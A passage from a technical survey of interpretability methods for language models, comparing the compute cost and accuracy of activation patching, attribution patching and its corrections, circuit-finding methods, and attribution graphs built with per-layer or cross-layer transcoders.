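In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The reference model has slightly narrower feed-forward blocks, so it has about 2.35 billion. Patching every neuron position in the reference model, at one forward pass each, would take 3.3 × 10²³ FLOPs for one prompt, or 5 per cent of the compute used to pretrain the model. A patch doesn't affect earlier layers or earlier positions, so those parts of the run could be reused, but this would reduce the compute only by a factor of about four, far too little to make patching every position practical.

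Attention heads are more manageable, since patching all 5,120 of them on a 1,000-token prompt takes about 10 minutes on eight A100s running at half their peak speed. But an effect found on one prompt may not appear on others, so analysts usually average over many. Patching the heads on 200 prompts would take the same server 32 hours.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Let M be the output score, a the component's activation on the first prompt, and δ the difference between its activations on the two prompts. The exact effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching replaces it with the gradient's prediction:

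estimated effect = ∇M · δ

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give δ for every component, and one backward pass from M gives every gradient. Each estimate is then a single dot product, so three passes are enough for 5,120 heads or billions of neurons.

Attribution patching treats everything after the patched component as linear, but the softmax in attention is often far from linear. Suppose a head attends to two positions. With full attention, the value at the first position would add 10 to the target logit, while the value at the second would add nothing. If the first position has an attention score of s and the second has a fixed score of 0, the softmax gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so the head adds 10/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to the logit.

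On the first prompt s is 6, so the weight is 0.998. Patching in a key from the other prompt lowers s to −2 and the weight to 0.119, which reduces the logit by 8.78. But the curve is almost flat at s = 6, with a slope of 0.0247, so attribution patching predicts a change of −8 × 0.0247 = −0.20. This estimate leaves out 98 per cent of the effect, and a ranking by estimated effect would rank this key low.

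### The AtP\* repairs

Kramár and colleagues developed AtP\* as an early attempt to prevent such misses. For queries and keys, it recomputes the softmax with the patched value and uses the gradient only for the computation after the softmax. In the example, the weight falls by 0.878 and each unit of weight is worth 10, so the estimate is −8.78, which is exactly right. Recomputing the softmax for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. On Pythia-12B, this step accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components.

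AtP\* also addresses cancellation. For example, if a component raises the logit by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, its total effect is 1. But if the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −5 instead of −4, the estimated total is zero. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, estimates all the effects again, and averages their absolute values. This takes one extra backward pass per layer, or 80 for the reference model, compared with three passes for the original method. Since each pass also gets longer as layers are added, the compute grows with the square of the depth.

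### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The software computes the Hessian-vector product Hδ without building H. It runs one backward pass to get the gradient g, keeps a record of that pass, and differentiates the number g · δ in a second backward pass. The dot product of Hδ with δ gives the correction. On Pythia-410M this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. Like other uses of second derivatives, it can't use fast attention software.

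When δ is large, the analyst can split the patch into K equal steps and apply the correction at each one. The bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/K², while compute grows in proportion to K. The softmax example shows why this can be necessary:

| Change in s | True effect | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −8.78 | −0.20 | −0.98 | −9.20 |
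| 2 to −6 | −8.78 | −8.40 | −33.99 | −9.07 |

In the first row, one step barely helps because the curve is nearly flat at the start and its second derivative is also small. In the second row, the gradient happens to be almost right, and the correction makes the estimate four times too large. Five steps come within 5 per cent in both rows.

Earlier corrections to attribution patching accounted only for the nonlinearity at the component itself. Zhang and Wang found that this local nonlinearity is a poor predictor of the error. The curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Corrections based on a neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than making no correction.

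### Results on fourteen model-task pairs

Zhang and Wang's experiments cover models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters and three tasks. The names task uses sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the dates task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year. In the facts task, it predicts the next word of a factual statement. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest exact effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

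| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2 | Dates | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Pythia-410M | Dates | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
| Pythia-410M | Facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
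| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Names | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Dates | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dates | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

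On the names task, five steps of the correction reduce the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 19.78 to 3.54 per cent. On the facts task, they reduce it only from 53.19 to 48.69 per cent, so the estimates for the most important heads are still off by about half the range. For Pythia-410M on the names task, a single step more than doubles the error, from 22.34 to 47.48 per cent, because the patches are too large for a quadratic approximation. Five steps reduce the error to 18.03 per cent.

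The figures for Gemma-2-2B on dates deserve less weight because the task requires patching a two-digit number that is one token, and Zhang and Wang note that Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers into two tokens.

Curvature doesn't seem to explain the large errors on facts. The integrated gradients in the table are computed separately for each head, moving only that head's activation from one value to the other. With enough steps, both this method and the multi-step correction must give the exact effect. Yet the error for both levels off at about 41 per cent on Gemma-2-2B and 32 per cent on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Because the two methods agree so closely, they are probably converging on the same value. If so, that value differs from the exact measurement, and more steps won't remove the error.

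With the same number of backward passes, five-step correction and ten-step integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of the nine pairs where both ran, and the correction did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang also report a 3.5-fold saving in backward passes on Pythia-410M names, but their evidence for it isn't good. Five steps of correction scored 18.03 per cent and 35 steps of integrated gradients scored 18.47 (lower is better), but integrated gradients with ten steps scored 17.26.

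The correction reduces error more for the typical head than for the important ones. Across all heads, it reduced the median error by 72 to 90 per cent, depending on the model. For the top five heads, one step reduced the error by 4 to 62 per cent, excluding the overshoot and the doubtful Gemma result. The correction hardly changes the overall order of the heads. On GPT-2 names, the rank correlation with exact patching was 0.568 before and 0.567 after.

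Still, individual heads can shift many places in the ranking. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words ranks 7th by exact effect, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so an analyst looking for the top 20 heads would have missed it. After the correction, it ranked 12th.

### What the correction costs

Integrated gradients with ten steps for each of 1,024 heads takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task, so they didn't run it on the larger models. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours.

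But exact patching of the same heads takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Integrated gradients also needs a forward pass for each backward pass, so by operation count it takes about 20 times as much compute as exact patching. At that ratio, exact patching would take about 30 GPU-hours, compared with 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients. The slowest run of the correction took about as long, so for attention heads in a model of this size, the correction may save little compute over measuring every effect exactly.

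The correction would take far less compute if one Hessian-vector product could serve all heads, and Zhang and Wang give this as the reason it scales. The earlier example, y = (2x₁ + x₂)² at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, shows the difficulty. Let both inputs rise by 1:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect, one input at a time | 24 | 11 | 35 |
| Gradient only | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Separate second-order corrections | 24 | 11 | 35 |
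| One joint second-order correction | 26 | 13 | 39 |

The joint product includes the interaction between x₁ and x₂ and splits it equally between them. The total matches the rise in y from 25 to 64 when both inputs change together, but each input's own effect is now too high. Correcting each component's effect separately requires a separate product for each one.

In a real model, a component's interactions with other components can be much larger than its own curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared the two for all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B. For the median head, the combined size of its interactions was 77 times its own curvature. With only 32 heads, the ratio was 5.8.

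Zhang and Wang's accuracy guarantee applies to separate corrections, but their figure of two backward passes per prompt is for a joint correction. The 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours also seem too long for a joint correction, since two backward passes on each of 50 to 200 short prompts should take minutes. These runs probably processed heads separately or included the exact patching used for comparison.

Correcting neurons separately can take longer than patching all of them exactly. On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues corrected 256 of the 14,336 neurons, which took about 19 seconds with one step and 169 seconds with five. Patching all 14,336 exactly took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as 15 exact checks, partly because the software ran the checks in batches and the products one at a time.

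### Whether the reliability score saves computation

Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the estimates that are likely to be wrong. They flag a component when its reliability score exceeds a threshold, where

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

The numerator of the score is the second-order correction itself, so once the software has computed the score, skipping the correction saves only one addition. Zhang and Wang report that selective correction on GPT-2 captured 97 per cent of the gain with 28 per cent of the compute, but this can hold only if obtaining the scores takes no compute.

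The score can save computation when the next stage takes more than one step. Five steps take ten backward passes per component. The analyst could instead take one step for every component, which takes two passes, and continue only with the flagged ones. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 7 to 19 per cent of components on three of the models, so the average would fall from ten passes per component to about three. The analyst could also measure the flagged components exactly, with one forward pass each.

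How much this helps depends on how well the score predicts errors. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were that far off. It would flag both rows of the softmax example, which have scores of 4.0 and 3.0, although the gradient is nearly right in the second. The score predicted errors much better when the quarter of components with the smallest patches was left out.

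### Correcting from a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, uses exact checks to correct the estimates that it doesn't check. For each layer, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run attribution patching on all the neurons.
2. Measure 64 neurons exactly, drawn evenly from the whole range of estimated effects.
3. Take the median error of those 64 and add it to every unmeasured estimate.
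4. Measure another 192 neurons exactly, choosing the ones with the largest estimated effects.

This works when most errors in a layer are in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with using the same running time to check only the largest estimates exactly. Guided-AP's average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower on Gemma-2-9B, 11 to 24 per cent lower on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent lower on Qwen3-32B. On the largest model, it checked 1 per cent of the 25,600 neurons in a layer and took 3.5 to 6.5 seconds.

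In a direct comparison on Gemma-2-9B, attribution patching's total error was already small, at 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of the total effect, and Guided-AP reduced it to between 0.7 and 1.2 per cent. The second-order correction did worse than Guided-AP, at 0.9 to 1.8 per cent, but it corrected only 256 neurons, whereas Guided-AP shifted all of them.

Some of the gain may come from rounding. Each exact effect is calculated by subtracting the same baseline output, so a rounding error in the baseline changes every effect by the same amount, and a shared shift would remove that error. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final scores at 64-bit precision, the gain on Qwen3-32B facts fell from 17.5 to 8.2 per cent, but the gain on all three Gemma tasks stayed above 10 per cent.

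The checks can also save compute over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, computed each head's average error, and used it to correct the head's average effect on new prompts. On prompts about facts, this reduced the error by 75 to 79 per cent with no further measurements. After roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts, it would have saved as much compute as the original measurements used. But on the names task with Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error by 52 per cent. The measurements were of cases with large estimated effects, whose errors probably weren't typical.

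On the reference model, 256 checks in each of 80 layers require 20,480 forward passes. That is less than 1 per cent of the passes needed to check all 2.3 million neurons, but it would still take up to 38 minutes for one 1,000-token prompt on eight A100s.

### Methods designed for circuits

Many analysts want to find a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. Several fast methods try to find circuits instead of measuring the effect of each component alone.

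All-at-once integrated gradients moves all components' activations together from their values on one prompt to their values on the other, and averages the gradients along the way. Ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes, regardless of the number of components. In the two-input example, the method gives 26 and 13, the same as the joint correction.

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of the backward pass. It recomputes each softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads attention more evenly. It also holds the normalisation factors fixed and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations.

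RelP also changes the backward pass, using rules that conserve the total attribution from one layer to the next. Layer-wise Target Propagation, described earlier and developed by Jantsch and colleagues, needs no second prompt.

The table lists the number of passes for one prompt pair on the reference model. The Guided-AP row covers neurons, and all other rows cover the 5,120 attention heads.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | What the tests measure |
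|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 5,120 | 0 | Exact effect of one component |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | Effect of one component |
| AtP\* | Fewer than 4 | 81 | Finding the largest single effects |
| Second-order correction, separate | 2 | At least 5,121 | Effect of one component |
| Integrated gradients, head by head, 10 steps | 51,200 | 51,200 | Effect of one component |
| Guided-AP, 256 checks per layer | 20,482 | 1 | Effect of one component |
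| Integrated gradients, all at once, 10 steps | 10 | 10 | Performance of a circuit |
| GIM | 2 | 1 | Removing many components together |
| RelP | 2 | 1 | Performance of a circuit |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 1 | 1 | Removing or keeping many components |

### Winning on circuits and losing on single components

Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two positions that both carry a value of 10. Removing one position shifts all the attention to the other, and the output stays at 10. Exact patching therefore gives each position an effect of zero. Removing both takes the output to zero, so a circuit that omits both will fail. Edin and colleagues call this compensation between positions self-repair, and compare the positions to two soldiers in a firing squad, both responsible even though either shot would have been enough.

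GIM is designed to give such components credit. That should help on tests that remove many components together, but the same credit counts as an error on a test of single components. GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task pairs when both were compared with exact patching of single heads. For GPT-2 on the names task, GIM's error was 54.71 per cent and attribution patching's was 18.07 per cent. Edin and colleagues also removed components cumulatively within each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. GIM beat attribution patching, AtP\* and integrated gradients in the early layers, but integrated gradients was slightly ahead in the middle and late layers.

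Even for single components, the choice of measure can reverse the result. In another of Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the typical error across heads from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent. GIM can improve the estimates for most heads while making them worse for the five most important ones.

More accurate estimates of individual effects often lead to better circuits, but not always. Zhang and Wang tested their five-step correction on six settings from a public circuit benchmark, which measures how well a circuit restores the model's performance and how closely it matches the full model's behaviour. The correction beat attribution patching and all-at-once integrated gradients on both measures in every setting except Gemma-2-2B on the names task. In that setting, all-at-once integrated gradients scored 3.29 for restoring performance, compared with 2.15 for the correction, and plain attribution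 patching stayed closest to the full model's behaviour. The correction did worse there even though its error on the same model's top five heads was only 6.58 per cent.

Jantsch and colleagues compared their method with exact patching on all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 prompts from the names task. The scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads matched. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise. Among the heads that mattered, the rank correlation was 0.905. The method explains only the target word's logit, so it misses heads that work by suppressing a competing word.

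Different circuit methods also give different results. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied all-at-once integrated gradients and RelP to six tasks on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36, and their circuits for the same task shared 23 per cent of the components found by either method. By the same measure, integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Many different circuits can pass the standard tests, so a good score doesn't show that a method has found the one the model uses.

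### Beyond 9 billion parameters

The pass counts apply to a model of any size, but the accuracy figures might not. Attribution patching's error shows no clear trend between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. It stays between 15 and 22 per cent on names and between 42 and 69 per cent on facts, so it depends more on the task than on model size. This weakly suggests that the error won't grow in larger models, but only four of the fourteen pairs involve models with 8 billion parameters or more.

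The best evidence above that size is Guided-AP's test on Qwen3-32B, which covered three layers and 10 to 40 prompts per task. Attribution patching's error on neurons was still about 2 per cent or less. No comparable test exists for the second-order correction, GIM or RelP. None of these experiments compares the estimates with exact patching on a 70-billion-parameter model.

The prompts are also much simpler than the text a deployed model handles. Most are a single sentence, and the patch usually comes from changing one word or swapping two names. Zhang and Wang tested a larger change, replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", and their correction still reduced the average error by 54 per cent on GPT-2 and 59 per cent on Pythia-410M. Long documents and multi-step reasoning remain untested.

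All the models are also dense. In a mixture-of-experts model, a patch can send a token to a different feed-forward block. This can make the output jump in a way that neither the gradient nor the Hessian can predict, so errors could be larger.

If attribution patching's error on a model has not been measured, an analyst can use the method to shortlist components and then check them with exact interventions. For the reference model and a 1,000-token prompt, 100 checks take about 11 seconds on eight A100s. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect the shortlist missed.

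## Attribution graphs: preparation cost, cost per prompt and faithfulness

Activation patching and attribution patching show which components affect an answer, but not what those components represent or how they influence one another. An attribution graph is meant to show both, for one prompt and one output token. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used these graphs to find out why Qwen3-14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a". The graph contained features for "accountant" that activated features promoting "an", which suggests that the model had selected the noun before writing the article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off such features, the models got worse at choosing "an".

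### Transcoders and frozen prompts

A readable graph needs units that each represent one concept. Neurons in a feed-forward block (MLP) often respond to several unrelated concepts, so analysts replace the block with a transcoder, which has many more units but keeps nearly all of them at zero. An encoder matrix gives each unit, or feature, a score, and scores below a threshold become zero. Each remaining feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the output. Analysts train the transcoder to match the original block's output with few active features.

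A per-layer transcoder replaces one block. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder instead, in which a feature reads from one layer and writes to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. The rest of their procedure works with either kind:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the active features.
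2. Replace each feed-forward output with the transcoder's version plus a fixed correction for whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections are the graph's error nodes.
3. Hold the attention weights and divisors constant.
4. Pick a target, which is either an output logit or an active feature, and run a backward pass from its input. Multiplying the gradient at each earlier node by what that node wrote gives the strength of every connection into the target.
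5. Repeat for the other targets, then remove the weak nodes and connections.

Freezing the attention weights and normalisation divisors makes the effects linear, as in Golden's linear mappings. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 2 in the direction that the target reads. Attention carries this to a later position with a weight of 0.5, and normalisation divides it by 4, so the feature contributes 3 × 2 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.75 to the target. With the weight and divisor frozen, doubling the activation doubles the contribution to 1.5. In the original model, doubling the activation might also raise the attention weight to 0.8 and the divisor to 5, for a contribution of 1.92.

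Within the frozen model, each connection is therefore exact, without the first-order error of attribution patching. But the graph doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

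Error nodes leave another gap, because nothing feeds into them. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the model's refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when a feature's suppression produced the answer.

### Training the transcoders

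Per-layer transcoders need one set of decoder weights for each layer, or L in total. A cross-layer transcoder reads from each layer and writes to that layer and every later one, with a separate set of decoder weights for each pair, or L(L + 1)/2 in total. For the reference model, that is 3,240 sets instead of 80, about 40 times as many. Both kinds need 80 encoders, so the cross-layer transcoder has about 21 times as many weights overall.

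Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on a billion tokens for the open model Gemma 2 2B would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 210 hours on one H100 at half its peak speed. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 3,844 hours. The usual rule of 6 FLOPs per weight per token reproduces both FLOP estimates to within about 6 per cent.

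The table applies that rule to the reference model, with 262,144 features per layer (32 times the width) and 3 billion tokens.

| | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of decoder weights | 80 | 3,240 |
| Total weights | 344 billion | 7.1 trillion |
| Storage at 16-bit precision | 0.7 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Training compute, FLOPs | 6.2 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| H100-hours at half of peak speed | 3,500 | 72,000 |
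| Share of the model's pretraining compute | 0.1% | 2% |

Training the cross-layer transcoder takes about 850 times as much compute as fitting the default Jacobian lens, and it also scales worse. At 32 features per unit of width, per-layer transcoders have about five times as many weights as the model, whatever the model's size, but the ratio for cross-layer transcoders grows with depth and reaches 100 in this case.

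Real training runs can be much slower than this estimate. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer on the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Training used 300 million tokens and took 17 hours on eight H100s, or about 140 GPU-hours. The transcoder has roughly 20 billion weights, so the rule gives only 21 GPU-hours at half of peak speed. At that run's efficiency, the 72,000 hours in the table would become nearly half a million.

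The run also needed the model's activations at every layer. Storing them in advance would have taken about 20 terabytes without compression, and compression reduced this to around 4. The reference model produces 20 times as much data per token. An operator can avoid the storage by computing activations during training, but then has to recompute them whenever training reuses the same text.

Much of the arithmetic is avoidable because most features are inactive. Draye and colleagues' library can look up only the active features' decoder vectors. In their test, this was faster when fewer than about 100 features were active. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that a similar technique makes the compute for a cross-layer transcoder grow roughly in proportion to depth instead of depth squared. The number of weights still grows with depth squared, and 14 terabytes of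 weights would fill the memory of 22 eight-GPU H100 servers, leaving no room for the other data that training must store.

The transcoders trained on larger models since 2025 reflect this difference. McDougall and colleagues at Google released per-layer transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) list per-layer transcoders for Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B in *circuit-tracer*, a software library for building the graphs. Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size it hasn't disclosed.

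### One backward pass per feature

Finding the active features already takes more compute than running the model. The reference model's encoders have 172 billion weights, so applying them to one token takes 344 billion FLOPs, about 2.5 times as many as a forward pass.

Each target then needs its own backward pass. These passes take much less compute than ordinary ones because the gradient stops at the feed-forward outputs and the attention weights. It flows only through each layer's value and output matrices, which hold about 9 per cent of the layer's parameters. A pass from a feature halfway up the model also covers only half the layers, so the average pass takes about 4 per cent as much compute as a forward pass.

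But a graph can need very many of them. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token prompt has 235,000 possible targets. Per-layer transcoders have a separate set of active features in every layer, so 50 per token in each layer would give the reference model 4 million targets for the same prompt.

Longer prompts have more targets, and each backward pass covers more tokens, so doubling the prompt's length quadruples the compute. With per-layer transcoders, doubling the model's depth also quadruples it. The table of connections grows just as fast, so memory becomes a problem too.

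Hanna and Ameisen therefore process only the 7,500 most influential features. They explain that the others are unlikely to matter and that large graphs are hard to fit in memory. The next table shows how much the cap saves on the reference model with a 1,000-token prompt. It excludes the encoders' compute and assumes each connection is stored at 32-bit precision.

| Graph for one output token | Backward passes | Compute, in forward passes | Memory for the connections |
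|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 235 active features per token | 235,000 | 10,000 | 300 gigabytes |
| Per-layer, 50 active features per layer and token | 4 million | 170,000 | 65 terabytes |
| Either kind, capped at 7,500 features | 7,500 | 330 | 2.7 gigabytes |

With the cap, Hanna and Ameisen's graphs took from a few seconds on Qwen3-0.6B to a minute or two on Qwen3-14B. Their prompts for the "a" or "an" task were a sentence or two long. Based on the operation count, the passes for one prompt should take a few seconds even on the 14B model. The rest of the time probably went into loading transcoder weights and starting many small operations. The *circuit-tracer* library keeps the decoders on disk by default because they are often much larger than the model.

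The cap keeps compute at a fixed multiple of the forward pass, but it discards more features as prompts get longer. At 1,000 tokens, 7,500 features are about 3 per cent of the active features in the cross-layer example and 0.2 per cent in the per-layer one. The software chooses them by starting at the output and repeatedly moving to the features that seem most influential so far. Ameisen and colleagues' version treats features the search never reaches as errors, so the graph can show what those features affected but not what activated them. Leaving features out probably matters little for a one-sentence prompt, but it is riskier for a long document, where an answer may depend on many weak contributions.

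Even a capped graph is too large to read, so researchers prune more nodes. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Someone then has to label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

Each graph also explains only one output token, so a 500-token answer needs 500 graphs. The software could reuse some connections from earlier graphs, because connections into a given feature don't change as the text grows.

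### How closely the graphs match the model

The error nodes guarantee that the frozen model reproduces the original output, so a matching output is not evidence that the graph is right. Without error nodes or freezing, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model gave the same top token as the original model on half of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they had selected prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

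A better test is to change a feature in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But the researchers kept the attention weights fixed in this test, so it couldn't detect errors caused by freezing them. Direct connections are also almost certain to pass because they follow from the decoder and encoder weights, so the useful evidence comes from effects that travel through several features.

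Those longer effects are less accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the frozen model and the original, the results one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences compounded with each layer, especially in the size of the effects, and larger transcoders did somewhat worse. A graph is therefore more reliable for showing which features directly affect their near neighbours than for tracing a long chain of reasoning.

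Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify and that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. At that rate, an analyst would need about four graphs, or 1,300 forward passes on the reference model with the cap, to get one useful graph. That is a manageable amount of compute for investigating a few suspicious responses. The low success rate is a bigger problem than the compute, because an investigator can't choose to look only at responses the method explains well.

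### How cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders can reproduce a model's output while misrepresenting how the model computed it. Researchers demonstrated this with a hand-built two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes intermediate values for the two XORs, and the second uses them to determine whether both XORs are true.

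They trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoders also reproduced the network's two steps. The cross-layer transcoder activated no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table that recognised combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output, so a graph based on it would show one step instead of two.

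The usual training penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. If one feature writes to four layers with strength 1, this vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write to one layer with strength 1 have a total length of 4, so the shortcut has a lower penalty.

A lookup table is unusually easy to learn when there are only 16 inputs, and the evidence from real language models is less direct. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top logit in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while those in per-layer graphs were spread fairly evenly across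 the model.

The two kinds of graph can also lead to different conclusions. When Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence, the cross-layer graph suggests that it memorised the word "sell". The per-layer graph also shows general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This suggests that the model uses a general step that the cross-layer graph missed, although nobody knows the full circuit for this text.

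### Per-layer or cross-layer

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs easier to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer. One missing feature is also less likely to break the shorter path. On another prompt, 61 per cent of the influence in the cross-layer graph came from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes, compared with 37 per cent in the per-layer graph. But the researchers acknowledge a drawback in the Copenhagen example, where the cross-layer graph hid the way Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in the per-layer graph.

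Ameisen and colleagues also found that cross-layer transcoders did as well as per-layer ones or better for the same training compute, because they need fewer features. This may not hold for deeper models. In the 18-layer model used for the comparisons, a cross-layer feature has about five times as many weights as a per-layer one. In the reference model it has 21 times as many, so the saving in features would have to be four times as large. Better software could reduce the extra compute but not the extra memory.

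Per-layer transcoders take far less compute to train than cross-layer transcoders, already exist for larger models, and keep successive steps separate. Their graphs are longer but don't seem much less faithful. In Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests, both kinds were about equally accurate on the direction of the effects. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) also finds that a vision model performs very similarly with either kind in place of its feed-forward blocks. For a model the size of the reference model, per-layer transcoders are more practical, and probably safer for checking whether the model went through an intermediate step.

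A possible compromise is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five, the reference model would need about 400 sets of decoder weights instead of 3,240, and features could no longer skip most of the model's layers. The researchers who proposed this had not yet tested it.

Useful graphs may also be possible without transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 sets of open transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron in the original model. In later layers, these features often account for about half or more of all feature activations. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the feed-forward block's Jacobian less closely.

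Shabalin and Piotrowski then kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear map to correct their combined output. For the reference model, that map would have 67 million weights per layer, 1/64 as many as the per-layer transcoder in the table. The corrected neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the feed-forward outputs less accurately. They also missed narrow concepts. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 76 per cent of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

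## Gradients with respect to the weights: training data and weight importance

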